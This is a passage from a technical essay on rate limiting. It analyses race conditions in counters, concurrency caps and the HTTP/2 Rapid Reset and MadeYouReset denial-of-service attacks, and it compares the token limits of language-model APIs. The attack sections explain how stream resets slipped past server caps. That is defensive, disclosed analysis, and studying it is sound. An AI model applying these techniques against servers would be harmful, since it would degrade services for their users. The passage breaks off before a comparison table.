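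The choice of counting key can also multiply the allowance within a single location. One of Cloudflare's example rules keeps a separate counter for each combination of IP address and API key header value. Unless another check rejects invalid keys, a client can invent a new value for every request and never reach the limit.

### Counts that arrive late

In 2017, Cloudflare's servers passed requests on and updated the count in the background, because waiting for the counter would have slowed legitimate visitors and an attack could have overwhelmed the store. Once the count exceeded the limit, the system stored a flag, and all the servers in the data centre began to block the client. Today the count can still lag behind requests by up to a few seconds.

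If the delay is *D* seconds and the client sends *a* requests per second, roughly *a* × *D* requests get through after the one that should have been the last. At 500 requests per second and a delay of 3 seconds, that is 1,500 extra requests, whether the limit is 10 or 1,000. The rule doesn't cap *a*, so the limit doesn't bound the burst. If somebody stops the client before *D* has passed, the limiter will not have refused any requests. The delay can be much longer elsewhere. Amazon Web Services' *Rate-based rule caveats* warns that requests to its firewall may arrive at too high a rate for several minutes before the limiter reacts.

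Once a client exceeds the limit, Cloudflare by default blocks it for a set time, even if it slows down. With a ten-minute block, the client in this example gets its 1,500 extra requests only once every ten minutes.

The count can also lag when it depends on the origin server's response. Some customers set rules that count only failed requests, which Cloudflare can recognise only from that response. In Cloudflare's example, the limit is one failure per 10 seconds, and two failures get through even though the requests arrive one after another. If the client sent a hundred requests together, every request sent before the second failure came back would pass. Other rules add up a score that the origin server reports for the work each request takes. With a limit of 400, requests that score 100, 200 and 150 all pass, for a total of 450. Limits on model tokens have the same problem when the length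 of a reply isn't known in advance.

### Parallel calls and one counter

A limiter can let through too many requests even with a single counter and no network delay. A typical limiter reads the count, compares it with the limit and then writes the new count. If two requests arrive together, both may read the count before either has changed it. In Guan's example, two requests both read 31 and write 32, when the correct count is 33.

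How far a window can exceed its limit L depends on the number of calls in flight, meaning calls that have read the counter but not yet updated it. Let F be the most calls a client can have in flight at once. Suppose first that every admitted call eventually adds one to the count and no addition gets lost. The last call admitted in a window must have read a count of at most L − 1. That count leaves out only the calls in flight, including the last call itself, and there are at most F of them. The window therefore admits at most L + F − 1 calls, which is 109 for a limit of 10 and 100 calls in flight.

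The limiter can admit far more calls if additions to the count can get lost, as in Guan's example. When a hundred parallel calls all read 0, each writes 1, so the limiter admits 100 calls but the count rises by only one. The client can do this ten times before the count reaches 10, by which time the limiter has admitted 1,000 calls. An agent that starts a hundred tool calls at once can cause either problem unintentionally.

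Cloudflare also offers a limiter to customers who run their own code in its data centres through its Workers service. It has recommended this limiter for all production uses since September 2025 (*Rate Limiting in Workers is now GA*, 2025). The Workers guide, *Rate Limiting*, explains that each check uses a locally stored count, which the system updates in the background. Several copies of a program may therefore all find the count below the limit and together admit more calls than it allows. Cloudflare gives no maximum for the excess.

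In May 2026, an engineer at Classmethod, a Japanese IT company, set a limit of 10 requests per 60 seconds on a test site and sent 100 requests from one IP address in 10 seconds (*I researched how to introduce rate limiting to a site*, 2026). A strict limiter would have refused 90 of them, but Cloudflare's refused only a few. Nearly ten times the limit can therefore get through, though one burst doesn't show how large the excess usually is.

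### Atomic updates

The fix is to make the check and the update atomic, so that no other call can run between them. For a fixed window, Redis's INCR command is enough, because it adds one to a counter and returns the new total in a single operation. If 100 calls arrive together, they receive the numbers 1 to 100 and the limiter admits only those numbered 1 to 10, so F drops out of the bound.

Sliding logs, sliding counters and token buckets need several operations per check. Johnston puts these operations into a short script that Redis runs without interruption. The alternative is to let calls proceed and start again if another call changed the count in the meantime. This works, but retries pile up when many calls compete for the same key, which is when a limiter is busiest. Desgats gave the same reason in 2017 for not using memcached's version of this method.

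For a strict limit across all its locations, Cloudflare advises customers to use a Durable Object, a small program with its own storage that exists only once for each key. Every call for that key goes to the same object, which checks and updates the count in one step. Classmethod's engineer also tested this method, and with the count in the object's memory, the limiter refused the eleventh call of a burst. But when the engineer sent five calls, waited 15 seconds and sent six more, all eleven passed, because Cloudflare can clear the memory of an object idle for 10 seconds. The engineer estimated that bursts of nine calls with pauses of 10 to 15 seconds would have got 36 to 54 calls a minute past a limit of 10. The limiter passed all the tests after it was changed to save the count to permanent storage.

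Even with perfect counting, requests could bypass the limit. The engineer's program applied it to only one web address and compared addresses character by character, so a request that spelled the same address with an encoded full stop reached the same resource-intensive function without being counted.

An atomic counter has to be in one place, and every call must wait for an answer from it. If a company sets one limit for the whole world, calls from far away are delayed, and if the counter becomes unreachable, the limiter has to admit everything or refuse everything. Guan therefore proposes a system that copies its counts between several machines, though it can lose some if a machine fails before passing them on. Guan argues that losing a few counts is better than turning away all legitimate traffic. According to Guan, the data-processing company Databricks went further with a limiter that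 reports counts in batches, which temporarily admits too many requests but improved its slowest response times tenfold.

This reasoning suits limits that protect servers, because a few hundred extra page loads do very little harm. It doesn't apply to limits on deletions or payments, where each extra call is harmful. For those, a limiter that refuses calls whenever it can't reach its counter still enforces the limit, though a counter outage would also block all legitimate calls.

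## Limits on concurrent calls: the DeepSeek API and the HTTP/2 Rapid Reset attacks

Token buckets and window counters limit how many calls a client may start, while a concurrency cap limits how many it may have in progress at once. Under a cap, a new call can begin only when a slot is free, so the number a client can make in a minute depends on how long each call lasts.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models, limits concurrent calls to its API, though at first it published no limit. In January 2025 the programmer Willison (2025), in *DeepSeek API Docs*, quoted documentation in which the company promised to try to serve every request, with delays when its servers were busy. Willison had seen no other hosted language model without rate limits, and noted that a customer with 10,000 prompts could in theory send hundreds at a time.

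DeepSeek's *Rate Limit & Isolation* now lists a cap for each account of 500 concurrent calls to deepseek-v4-pro and 2,500 to the smaller deepseek-flash. It lists no cap on requests or model tokens per minute. Customers can apply for a higher concurrency cap at no extra charge. The current figures date from September 2026 or later, because DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) introduces the name deepseek-flash that month. The log doesn't record when DeepSeek first capped concurrent calls.

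### When a call starts and stops counting

A call to DeepSeek takes up a slot from the moment the client sends it until the model's response is complete, including any time spent waiting for the model to start. A call that would exceed the cap gets a 429 error. When the servers are busy, DeepSeek holds the connection open and sends empty lines or comments to keep it alive. If the model hasn't started on the request after 10 minutes, DeepSeek closes the connection.

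The cap covers the whole account, so a company that gives each of its agents a separate API key still has 500 slots. A business can label each call with a user_id to keep its customers apart. On an ordinary account, all the labels share the same 500 slots, and one busy customer can fill them. On an account with a raised cap, each label also has a limit of 500 (or 2,500 for deepseek-flash), but the account's total cap still applies however many labels it uses.

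DeepSeek's definition does not specify whether a slot becomes free as soon as a client disconnects halfway through a response or only when the model stops generating. The HTTP/2 Rapid Reset attacks of 2023 exploited web servers that freed the slot immediately but were still doing work for the cancelled request.

### The rate depends on the length of the calls

Let C be the cap and d the time one call lasts. A single slot can start a new call at most once every d seconds, so in an interval of length T it starts at most T/d calls, rounded up. With C slots,

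N(T) = C × ⌈T/d⌉.

A client reaches this bound by filling all the slots at once and replacing each call the moment it ends. Real clients fall slightly short because the next call takes a little time to reach the server. If calls vary, d must be the length of the shortest call the client can make, since N(T) is a worst case.

For a very short interval the bound is C, and over a long one the rate approaches C/d. The long-run rate follows from Little's law, which says that in any system that people or things enter and leave, the average number inside equals the average arrival rate times the average stay. If 40 customers an hour enter a café and each stays half an hour, there are 20 people in it on average. A café with 20 seats therefore can't serve more than 40 customers an hour who each stay half an hour, but it could serve 80 if they stayed for 15 minutes. The law holds even if arrivals are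 irregular, as long as departures match arrivals over time.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses the same formula for Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. AWS tells customers to estimate their concurrency by multiplying average requests per second by average duration in seconds. The number of requests per second that a cap allows therefore depends on how long the functions run. In one AWS example, a concurrency of 10 allows 20 requests a second when each takes half a second, and 5 when each takes two seconds.

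With the 500 slots that DeepSeek allows for deepseek-v4-pro, the bound works out as follows:

| Length of each call, d | An instant | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 500 | 500 | 500 | 30,000 |
| 10 seconds | 500 | 500 | 3,000 | 180,000 |
| 1 second | 500 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 1,800,000 |

Willison's 10,000 prompts would take 20 minutes if each answer took a minute, but 20 seconds if each took a second.

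The first column of figures never changes, and its value is small relative to the traffic the cap can sustain. To sustain 30,000 calls a minute, a sliding log with a one-minute window must admit all 30,000 at once from an idle client, while 500 slots sustain the same rate with a peak of 500 if each call lasts one second. A limit that sustains r calls a second permits a burst of rW if it uses a window of W seconds, and rd if it caps concurrency and calls last d seconds. The cap therefore has the smaller burst whenever a call is shorter than the window. Of the rules so far, only strict spacing permits a smaller burst.

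A concurrency cap doesn't limit how many requests arrive per second. If an operator chooses 500 slots because answers usually take a minute, a client that asks only for one-word answers, each taking a second, can send 60 times the expected traffic without the cap refusing a call. AWS closes this gap with a second limit. According to AWS's *Lambda quotas*, the number of synchronous requests a function can receive per second, meaning requests whose caller waits for the result, is at most ten times its concurrency. A function with 1,000 slots can receive at most 10,000 synchronous requests a second, even if each finishes in a millisecond.

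If each call lasts d seconds, a rate limit that admits up to N(d) calls in that time allows up to N(d) to be in progress at once. LLM Gateway's *Concurrent Request Limits and Overload Protection* describes a client that stays within 600 requests a minute but holds 1,200 connections open, because each response streams for two minutes. LLM Gateway, which passes applications' calls on to many different models, therefore added concurrency caps of between 100 and 2,000 for customers who pay by use. Its enterprise customers are exempt from the per-minute limits but not from the concurrency limit.

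DeepInfra, another company that hosts models, allows 200 concurrent requests per model. It advises clients with large jobs to stay under the cap with a token bucket. That works only if the client knows how long its calls last, because b + rd must be no more than 200. If calls can take two minutes, a bucket that holds 80 credits and regains one a second allows at most 200 concurrent calls. A client can avoid this calculation by counting its unfinished calls instead.

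### How cancelled requests escaped the cap

The bound C/d assumes that a call ends at the same time for the limiter and the server, which was often not the case in HTTP/2, a version of the web's protocol.

Under HTTP/1.1, a server has to answer the requests on one connection in order, so browsers open up to six connections to each site. HTTP/2 lets many requests share a connection, each in its own stream. Because a client can then start a lot of work at once, a server can announce how many streams the client may have active on the connection. The specification recommends a limit of at least 100.

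HTTP/2 also lets a client cancel a request by sending a short message called a reset. If someone scrolls quickly past a page of photographs, the browser can cancel the requests for those that have left the screen. Under the specification, a reset closes the stream immediately, and a closed stream doesn't count towards the cap, so the client can open another without waiting for a reply.

Akamai's *A Coordinated Response to MadeYouReset HTTP/2 Protocol Attacks* explains why the server detects no violation. Messages on a connection arrive in the order the client sent them, so the server processes the closing of an old stream before the opening of a new one, and its count of open streams never passes 100. But many servers start work as soon as a request arrives and can't stop it immediately. A client can send 100 requests that each take a lot of computation, cancel them all, send 100 more and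 repeat this indefinitely.

The technique became known as Rapid Reset. Cloudflare's *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset* (2023) describes a test on an ordinary web server with a cap of 100 streams. The client sent 1,000 requests, 525 in the first packet and the rest soon afterwards, and the server detected no breach of the cap. Nothing the server sent back slowed the client down, so only the capacity of the client's connection limited how many requests it could make.

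For the server's count, d in the formula was the brief time between a request and its reset, so C/d had almost no upper limit. The load on the processors depended instead on the time the server needed to do the work or abandon it. If a client sends and cancels 10,000 requests a second and the server takes a tenth of a second to abandon each, then by Little's law 1,000 requests are in progress while the count stays at 100 or below.

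The attacks began in late August 2023. Cloudflare measured a peak of just above 201 million requests a second, nearly three times its previous record, from about 20,000 machines, or roughly 10,000 requests a second from each. Cloudflare notes that some networks of hijacked computers have hundreds of thousands of machines, and that the entire web normally handles only 1 to 3 billion requests a second. Kiner and April (2023), in *Google mitigated the largest DDoS attack to date*, report a higher peak of 398 million requests a second, in an attack that lasted two minutes. The largest attack of the year before peaked at 46 million.

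Both companies kept most of their services running. On Cloudflare's network, about 1% of requests failed during the first wave, peaking at around 12% for a few seconds on 29 August. Its servers had to pass each request from one program to another before they could block it, and the link between the two programs filled up.

### Counting resets or counting work

Lowering the cap doesn't help, because a client that resets streams can send requests at the same rate under any cap above zero. It can also harm legitimate visitors, as Cloudflare found when it reduced its cap to 64 during the attacks. Many browsers assume a cap of 100 before they receive the server's, so on a page with a large image gallery they sent 100 requests immediately. Cloudflare refused the 36 above its cap. An older defence counted those refusals as misbehaviour and closed the connection, so the page failed to load. When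 Cloudflare realised this, it changed the cap to 100.

Cloudflare already closed connections on which its servers had to reset too many streams, and extending this rule to resets sent by clients worked against the attacks. The rule depends on a judgement that normal clients don't cancel requests heavily. Thomson and Pardue (2023) warned in *Using HTTP/3 Stream Limits in HTTP/2* that some applications may need to cancel many requests and could suffer from such a rule. The patch for nginx, a widely used web server, instead limited how many new streams the server would accept in one pass through its event loop, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare, Google and AWS Disclose HTTP/2 Zero-Day Vulnerability*.

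A different approach keeps the single cap but changes what it counts. Tarreau (2023), a developer of the load balancer HAProxy, wrote on an IETF mailing list that HAProxy counts the requests its application layer is still handling, whatever their status in the protocol. If a client sends 100 requests and then resets them all, they still take up 100 slots, and HAProxy stops at the 101st until it has finished with some of the others. An nginx developer replied that nginx also counted requests this way, and that the new patch was an additional limit. The developer conceded that this departs from the specification. A client that cancels some requests and immediately replaces them, as the specification allows, may be refused.

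HAProxy's developers had run into the problem years earlier, without any attacker, when they placed one copy of the program in front of another with too short a timeout on the front copy. Requests kept timing out before the slower copy behind it had begun to process them, and the front copy sent a reset each time. Tarreau had described on the mailing list in 2019 how the same sequence could be used as an attack.

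An AI agent could do the same by accident. Suppose its software drops a call after 30 seconds and retries, but the server needs five minutes to finish and keeps working after the client disconnects. If each disconnection frees a slot, an agent with a cap of 10 will soon have 100 calls running. LLM Gateway frees a slot when the response ends or the connection closes, so its cap limits the load on the models behind it only if they also stop when the client disconnects.

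Thomson and Pardue drafted a change to HTTP/2 that would have added a rule from QUIC, the transport protocol used by its successor, HTTP/3. In QUIC, a client that has cancelled a stream can't open another until the server sends a message permitting more. Clients could have declined to use the rule in HTTP/2, and the draft expired in May 2024.

Kazuho Oku, a developer of the H2O web server, doubted that permission from the server would be enough. If a server takes 100 microseconds to clear 100 cancelled requests, a client that waits for permission can still send 100 more every 100 microseconds, or a million a second. Tarreau answered that the practical problem is concurrency, not rate, because a server can wait until it has released all the resources of the old requests before it invites new ones. The two positions are compatible. Counting cancelled requests until they are cleared keeps at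 most 100 in progress, but C/d is still a million a second if d is 100 microseconds. Oku also pointed out that the attack becomes less efficient as the load grows, because the server takes longer to clear each batch.

### MadeYouReset

In 2025 three researchers at Tel Aviv University, Gal Bar Nahum, Anat Bremler-Barr and Yaniv Harel, published a variant they called MadeYouReset. The client deliberately sends invalid control messages, and the specification requires the server to respond by resetting the stream. The stream then stops counting toward the concurrency limit, just as if the client had cancelled it.

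The HTTP/2 Rapid Reset attacks exploited the same accounting gap. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, describes a mismatch between the streams that the protocol counts as active and the requests that the server is still processing. When a client reset a stream, the protocol stopped counting it, but many servers still computed the full response before discarding it. A client could therefore make a server handle an unlimited number of requests at once over one connection.

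Since many companies had repaired their servers in 2023, the new attack tested the repairs:

- Varnish (2025), which makes software that stores copies of web pages, had limited how many resets it would accept on one connection, and the new attack got past that limit.
- Software for the Rust programming language called hyper also counted resets, including those that the client provoked. According to seanmonstar (2025), in *hyper HTTP/2 (Didn't) MadeYouReset*, its developers had forgotten one kind of invalid message. Even so, hyper cancels the work itself when a stream is reset, so its cap held and the only cost was extra processing.
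- The web server in the Go programming language had capped the number of requests it processes at once. Its developers told CERT/CC that they did not believe the attack affected it, since their cap takes no account of who resets the stream or why.

A limit that counts resets works only if its designers anticipate every way of causing one, which a limit on running work doesn't require. However, the developers of Envoy, another program that relays web traffic, tested their 2023 fix and found that it stopped MadeYouReset too. In *MadeYouReset*, Forster, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) judge that the 2023 measures had given most major implementations substantial protection. Akamai knew of no live attacks that used the new method, so these assessments rest on tests by the developers and researchers.

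In its statement to CERT/CC, the IETF's HTTP group called the flaw an implementation issue rather than a fault in the protocol, because the specification warns servers about this kind of abuse and nothing in the protocol stops them from defending themselves. The group was correct that servers could defend themselves, as HAProxy and Go did. But the specification also defines which streams count towards the cap, and a server that followed that definition and added no other defence was open to both attacks.

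A concurrency cap bounds the load only if each call keeps its slot until the work it started has ended. Freeing the slot when the connection closes or a reply arrives is safe only if the work always ends at the same time.

### Agents that start background jobs

Agents' tools often fail this test even when nobody cancels a call. An agent may ask a tool to train a model, copy a database or send a long series of emails. The tool starts the job and replies within a fraction of a second that it has started. A limiter that counts tool calls in progress then stops counting the call, although the job is still running.

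Suppose a cap allows an agent 10 tool calls at once, each call returns after a tenth of a second, and each starts a job that runs for 10 minutes. The agent can start 100 jobs a second and have 60,000 running after 10 minutes, although the limiter never counts more than 10 calls at once. If each job kept its slot until it finished, at most 10 would run at once, and the agent could start only 60 an hour on average.

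Cloud services can cap the jobs instead of the calls that start them. AWS doesn't apply its limit of ten times the concurrency to asynchronous Lambda calls, where the caller doesn't wait for the result. Only the function's available concurrency, which counts running functions, limits the total. AWS also describes a design in which a web interface puts each job directly into a queue. A Lambda function takes jobs from the queue and records their progress in a database, where clients can look it up. The function's concurrency and the number of jobs it takes at a time determine how fast the jobs are processed.

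This protects the processors but doesn't stop an agent from requesting too much. The interface accepts 10,000 requests a second by default, so a runaway agent could queue 600,000 jobs in a minute. As with a leaky bucket used as a queue, stopping the agent would not cancel the queued jobs. To limit requests, a slot would have to cover a job's waiting time as well as its running time, as DeepSeek's slots do.

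Some effects also outlast the work. Deleting a record may take a tenth of a second, so 10 slots allow 6,000 deletions a minute, and the records stay deleted after the slots are free. A cap can bound this kind of harm only if each deletion keeps its slot until someone has checked it or it has been undone. No more than C deletions per key can then be awaiting a check at any time. If someone checks each one properly and stops the agent at the first mistake, the harm is at most h × K × C, where h is the most harm one deletion can do and K is the number of keys. The bound no longer depends on the response time R, because the agent can't continue until a person responds. But this slows the agent down. If each check takes an hour, 10 slots allow only 10 deletions an hour.

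### What concurrency caps do well

Servers mostly run out of resources that calls occupy while they last, such as memory, connections and processor time. A cap on calls in progress limits the use of these resources directly. AWS says it has such a cap because a single customer could otherwise exhaust the capacity that all customers share. How well the cap protects a server depends on how much each call can occupy. Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* reported in 2026 that a single client could tie up 32 gigabytes of memory on some web servers because they didn't adequately limit the memory one request could use.

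A concurrency cap also slows clients down when the server slows down. If a server normally needs 10 seconds per call, a cap of 500 calls in progress and a limit of 3,000 calls a minute both sustain 50 calls a second. If a fault makes each call take 40 seconds, the per-minute limit still admits 50 a second, and the number in progress climbs to 2,000. The cap keeps that number at 500 and admits only 12.5 calls a second, without anyone changing a setting. Some schedulers also adjust the cap itself to the load.

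A concurrency cap also works without an estimate of how long a call will last, because it takes one slot when the call starts and frees it when the call ends. A limiter that counts model tokens has to estimate the length of the answer, which is hard to predict, or correct its count afterwards. Since slots free up continuously, a refused client has no window to wait out, and according to LLM Gateway a retry after a short pause typically succeeds.

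With shared slots, though, long calls crowd out short ones. If one team's agents fill all 500 slots with 10-minute requests, a colleague's one-second question is refused until one of those requests finishes. Those 500 calls would barely count toward a limit on requests per minute. This is one reason some providers, such as Kimi, use several kinds of limit together.

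## Limits on requests and model tokens together: the Anthropic, OpenAI and Kimi APIs

Companies that sell access to language models combine several limits partly because calls differ so much in size. One call may include a long document or ask for a long answer, while another is a short question. AWS's *Scaling and throughput best practices* advises customers to plan by model tokens and calls in progress, because two workloads with the same number of requests per minute can need very different amounts of capacity.

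### The published limits

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes three limits per minute on the company's main API: requests, input tokens (the text the model reads) and output tokens (the text it writes). Each organisation has a separate allowance for each model or small group of models. These were the limits for Claude Opus 5.5 on 1 December 2026, along with the most an organisation could spend in a calendar month on all models:

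| Tier | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute | Spending per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 | $500 |
| Build | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Scale | 13,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 | $200,000 |

Start is the lowest tier with published figures. Some new customers begin in an Evaluation tier, with lower limits that rise automatically as they use the API. In October 2025, Anthropic allowed customers in its lowest tier 50 requests, 30,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens a minute for its Opus models. The highest published tier then had the limits that Start has now.

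Anthropic enforces these limits with token buckets but doesn't state their capacity. It says allowance refills continuously up to the maximum, which suggests b = L, as at Let's Encrypt. It also warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request per second, which suggests a much smaller bucket. A client that has been idle and has a limit of 4,000 requests a minute could therefore make anywhere from about 67 to more than 4,000 small calls in the first second.

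OpenAI's limits per minute and per day depend on the model and on how much the customer has paid so far. Customers can look up their limits in their account settings. Some related models share one limit.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, uses four meters: calls in progress, requests per minute, tokens per minute and tokens per day. Moonshot AI's *Recharge and Rate Limiting* gave these limits in July 2026 for some of its six tiers:

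| Tier | Total paid so far | Calls in progress | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | 1 | 3 | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| 1 | $10 | 50 | 200 | 2,000,000 | No limit |
| 3 | $100 | 200 | 5,000 | 3,000,000 | No limit |
| 5 | $3,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | No limit |

The figures may have changed since then. Moonshot AI announced that it would revise its limits in August, after a rise in abnormal high-frequency requests made its service less stable. It also restricts accounts when it detects abnormal activity on them, and says nobody can lift these restrictions.

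### Which limit binds

As with a stack of window limits, the strictest meter decides how many calls get through. If a client can use at most A units of a meter in time T, and each call uses c units, the meter allows A/c calls. With several meters,

N(T) ≤ the smallest value of A/c.

For Claude Opus 5.5 in the Start tier, a client can therefore sustain the smallest of three numbers of calls per minute: 4,000, 2,000,000 divided by the input tokens that count, and 400,000 divided by the output tokens. Input that the model has already processed, and that Anthropic has stored in a cache, does not count. The table works out the result for several kinds of call:

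| Call | Request limit allows | Input limit allows | Output limit allows | Calls per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens in, none cached; 1,000 out | 4,000 | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| 100,000 in, 95% cached; 1,000 out | 4,000 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 100,000 in, 99% cached; 1,000 out | 4,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 100,000 in, 99% cached; 200 out | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 200 in, none cached; 50 out | 4,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

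The limit of 4,000 requests per minute matters only when calls average no more than 500 uncached input tokens and 100 output tokens. The limits are sustained rates, so if the buckets hold a full minute's allowance, a client that has been idle could make up to twice as many calls in its first minute.

With Kimi's limits, the length of the calls matters too. A Tier 1 customer has 50 concurrent slots, so if each call lasts a minute, the customer can make only 50 calls a minute. If each call lasts five seconds, the slots would allow 600 a minute, but the request limit allows only 200. If each call also counts as 20,000 tokens, the limit of 2,000,000 tokens a minute allows only 100.

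A daily limit can make the sustained rate far lower than the limit per minute suggests. Kimi's Tier 0 allows 1,500,000 tokens a day, three times its allowance per minute, so a client can use up the day's tokens in three minutes with nine calls of about 167,000 tokens each. It then has to wait until the daily allowance returns, so its average over the whole day is about 1,040 tokens a minute, 1/480 of the limit per minute. The daily limit doesn't restrict a runaway program in its first minute, but it holds the program to three minutes' worth of tokens if nobody notices until the evening.

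On Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service for models from several companies, a daily limit usually has no such effect. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*, the default daily quota is the quota per minute times the number of minutes in a day, so a client can run at full speed all day before reaching it.

### Cached input

An AI agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn, including its instructions, tool descriptions and the results so far. Only the last part is new. The provider can cache its processing of the rest, which saves work. Anthropic bills the cached tokens at a fraction of the normal price, and its input limits count new tokens and tokens written to the cache, but not tokens read from it.

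If a share s of a client's input comes from the cache, the client can send 1/(1 − s) times as much input as the limit states. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2,000,000 tokens and 80% cached input can send 10,000,000 tokens a minute. At 95% the factor is 20, so the 400 calls a minute in the second row of the table include 40,000,000 input tokens, 38,000,000 of them from the cache.

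Leaving cached tokens out of the input limit makes sense for a limit meant to protect servers, because cached tokens take less work to process. But it also lets an agent take many more turns under the same advertised limit. Suppose each turn of an agent with 100,000 tokens of context leads to one deletion. Without caching, the input limit holds the agent to 20 deletions a minute. With 95% of the context cached, the input and output limits both allow 400. A customer who worked out a safe token limit from uncached calls would have to recalculate it after turning on caching.

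But if 100 agents start a burst by sending the same 100,000 tokens at once, before the cache holds them, every copy counts in full, and 20 copies use up the minute's allowance.

Meters differ in how they count cached input. Bedrock ignores cached reads, as Anthropic's standard limits do. Anthropic also sells priority capacity, whose meter counted a cached token as a tenth of a token in November 2025. The call with 95,000 cached and 5,000 new tokens would count as 14,500 on that meter, so caching would allow about seven times as many calls, instead of twenty times as many. Moonshot AI counts the tokens in the request and mentions no exception for cached ones.

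These limits count calls to the model, not the actions that a reply sets off through an agent's tools, which the OpenClaw inbox case will cover. Moonshot AI limits web searches separately. According to its *Recharge and Rate Limiting*, as of November 2026, a Tier 1 customer can call each of two search services three times a second, for a total of 360 searches a minute, without using any of the allowance for model calls. On Anthropic's agent-hosting service, which has its own limit, an organisation can make 300 requests a minute to create things such as agents and sessions, so a program that created only sessions could start up to 300 a minute.

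### Reserving the output in advance

A limiter can estimate the size of a call's input before the model starts work, but the length of the answer is not yet known. Clients can set a maximum, usually with the max_tokens parameter, and the provider cuts the answer off there. Many answers are much shorter than the maximum.

One solution is to count the longest possible answer against the token limit at the start. Moonshot AI adds the maximum answer length, or a default if the client sets none, to the number of tokens in the request. The count doesn't change if the answer is short, although the bill includes only the output tokens that the model wrote. In Tier 1, a call with 3,000 input tokens and a maximum of 32,000 output tokens counts as 35,000, so the customer can make 57 such calls a minute. If answers averaged 1,000 tokens and only actual usage counted, each call would count as 4,000, and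 the customer would reach the limit of 200 requests a minute first.

The same rule makes it easy to waste an allowance. In Tier 0, nine calls with a large enough maximum could use up the whole day's tokens even if they asked only for one-word answers, assuming the daily count works the same way as the per-minute count.

The advantage is that the model can never process more tokens than the limiter has counted, however many calls the client makes in parallel, because the limiter counts the worst case in advance.

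OpenAI counts less, taking the larger of max_tokens and an estimate of the request's tokens from its length in characters. A request with 50,000 input tokens and a maximum of 50,000 for the answer would count as 50,000 but could use 100,000. Actual use can reach twice the count when the input and the maximum output are equal, but the gap is small when one is much larger than the other. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrects the count once the answer is complete, or whether cached input counts.

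Some providers return the unused part of the reservation. Databricks checks a call's maximum output against the output limit before admitting it, refuses the call if it doesn't fit, and credits back the unused tokens when the call finishes. Until at least October 2025, Anthropic did much the same. Under this system, a generous maximum reduces the client's allowance only while the call is running, but this can still be a serious restriction when calls are long. If a customer has a limit of 400,000 output tokens a minute and sends calls with a maximum of 32,000 each, the limiter admits 12 at once and refuses the thirteenth, even if each call will produce only a few hundred words.

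### Counting the output as it appears

Anthropic now counts output tokens as the model writes them, and max_tokens has no effect on the count. Clients can therefore set a high maximum without losing any allowance. But when a call starts, its number of output tokens is unknown, and the model hasn't yet written most of the output for the calls already running.

Suppose that the limiter admits a call whenever the output bucket isn't empty and that running calls may finish. Let F again be the most calls in flight at once, and M the longest answer that one call can produce. When the bucket runs dry, at most F calls are still running, and each can write at most M more tokens. The limiter admits no new calls until the balance is positive again, so the overshoot is at most F × M. If the limiter records the overshoot as a debt that the client has to work off, the most output tokens that the model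 can write in time T is

b + rT + F × M.

The last term can be much larger than the others. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* gives the model's maximum output as 128,000 tokens. The model's Start tier limits are 1,000 requests, 2,000,000 input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. If the buckets hold a full minute's allowance, an idle client can start 1,000 calls at once, each with up to 2,000 input tokens. Together, the calls could produce 128,000,000 output tokens, or 320 minutes' worth of the output limit.

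At an assumed 50 tokens a second per call, the calls would empty the output bucket in about nine seconds and keep writing for another 42 minutes. Over the whole time, they would produce about seven times as much as a strict output limit would have allowed. If the limiter leaves the balance at zero instead of recording a debt, the client could also start new calls whenever a little allowance came back, so the output limit would hardly reduce the long-run rate.

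Anthropic says that it evaluates output limits in real time, but not whether it stops a running answer when the allowance runs out, lets the balance go below zero, or caps the number of calls in progress. It also limits how fast usage may grow, which might cause it to refuse part of the burst. F × M is therefore an upper bound under the stated assumptions, not a measurement of what Anthropic's servers admit.

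A client can greatly lower the bound by setting its own maximum. With max_tokens at 2,000, the same 1,000 calls could write at most 2,000,000 tokens. Anthropic says that a high maximum has no downside for rate limits. That is true of how tokens are counted, but a low maximum still limits how much a program can spend on a single answer before anyone notices.

### Amazon Bedrock's two methods

Bedrock combines the two approaches differently at each of its two endpoints (the web addresses to which clients send their calls). AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* describes the method at the older one, bedrock-runtime. When a call starts, AWS deducts the input tokens plus max_tokens from a single allowance for input and output. It adjusts the deduction while the model writes and sets the final amount at the end.

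The settlement counts each output token as more than one. The multiplier, which AWS calls the burndown rate, is 10 for Claude Opus 5.5, 15 for version 4.8 of Anthropic's models, and 5 for versions up to 4.7. In AWS's example, a call with a multiplier of 5 has 4,000 input tokens that count and writes 1,000 output tokens, so AWS deducts 9,000 in the end. At the start, it deducts 36,000 if max_tokens is 32,000, but only 5,250 if max_tokens is 1,250.

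The reservation leaves out the multiplier, so the final charge can exceed it. If the multiplier is k and the model writes all m tokens that the client allows, the excess is (k − 1) × m tokens. For Claude Opus 5.5 and an answer of 1,250 tokens, that is 11,250 tokens. A client that sets its maximum accurately, as AWS recommends, can therefore start more calls than its allowance will cover. The adjustments during the calls reduce the effect, but AWS doesn't say how often it makes them.

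AWS's newer endpoint, bedrock-mantle, has separate limits on input and output tokens and no limit on requests per minute. Unusually, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, the service reserves max_tokens against the input limit and returns the unused part later. Output counts against the output limit as the model generates it. If the output allowance runs out mid-answer, the model stops, and the client receives the unfinished text and the reason it stopped.

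Stopping the answer removes nearly all of the overshoot, but the customer pays for text that may be useless, and an agent that receives half of a long program or of a tool call has to detect this and retry. A provider that lets running calls finish avoids that waste but can't enforce its limit exactly.

The next table compares the methods for one call with 3,000 uncached input tokens, a maximum of 32,000 output tokens and an actual answer of 1,000:

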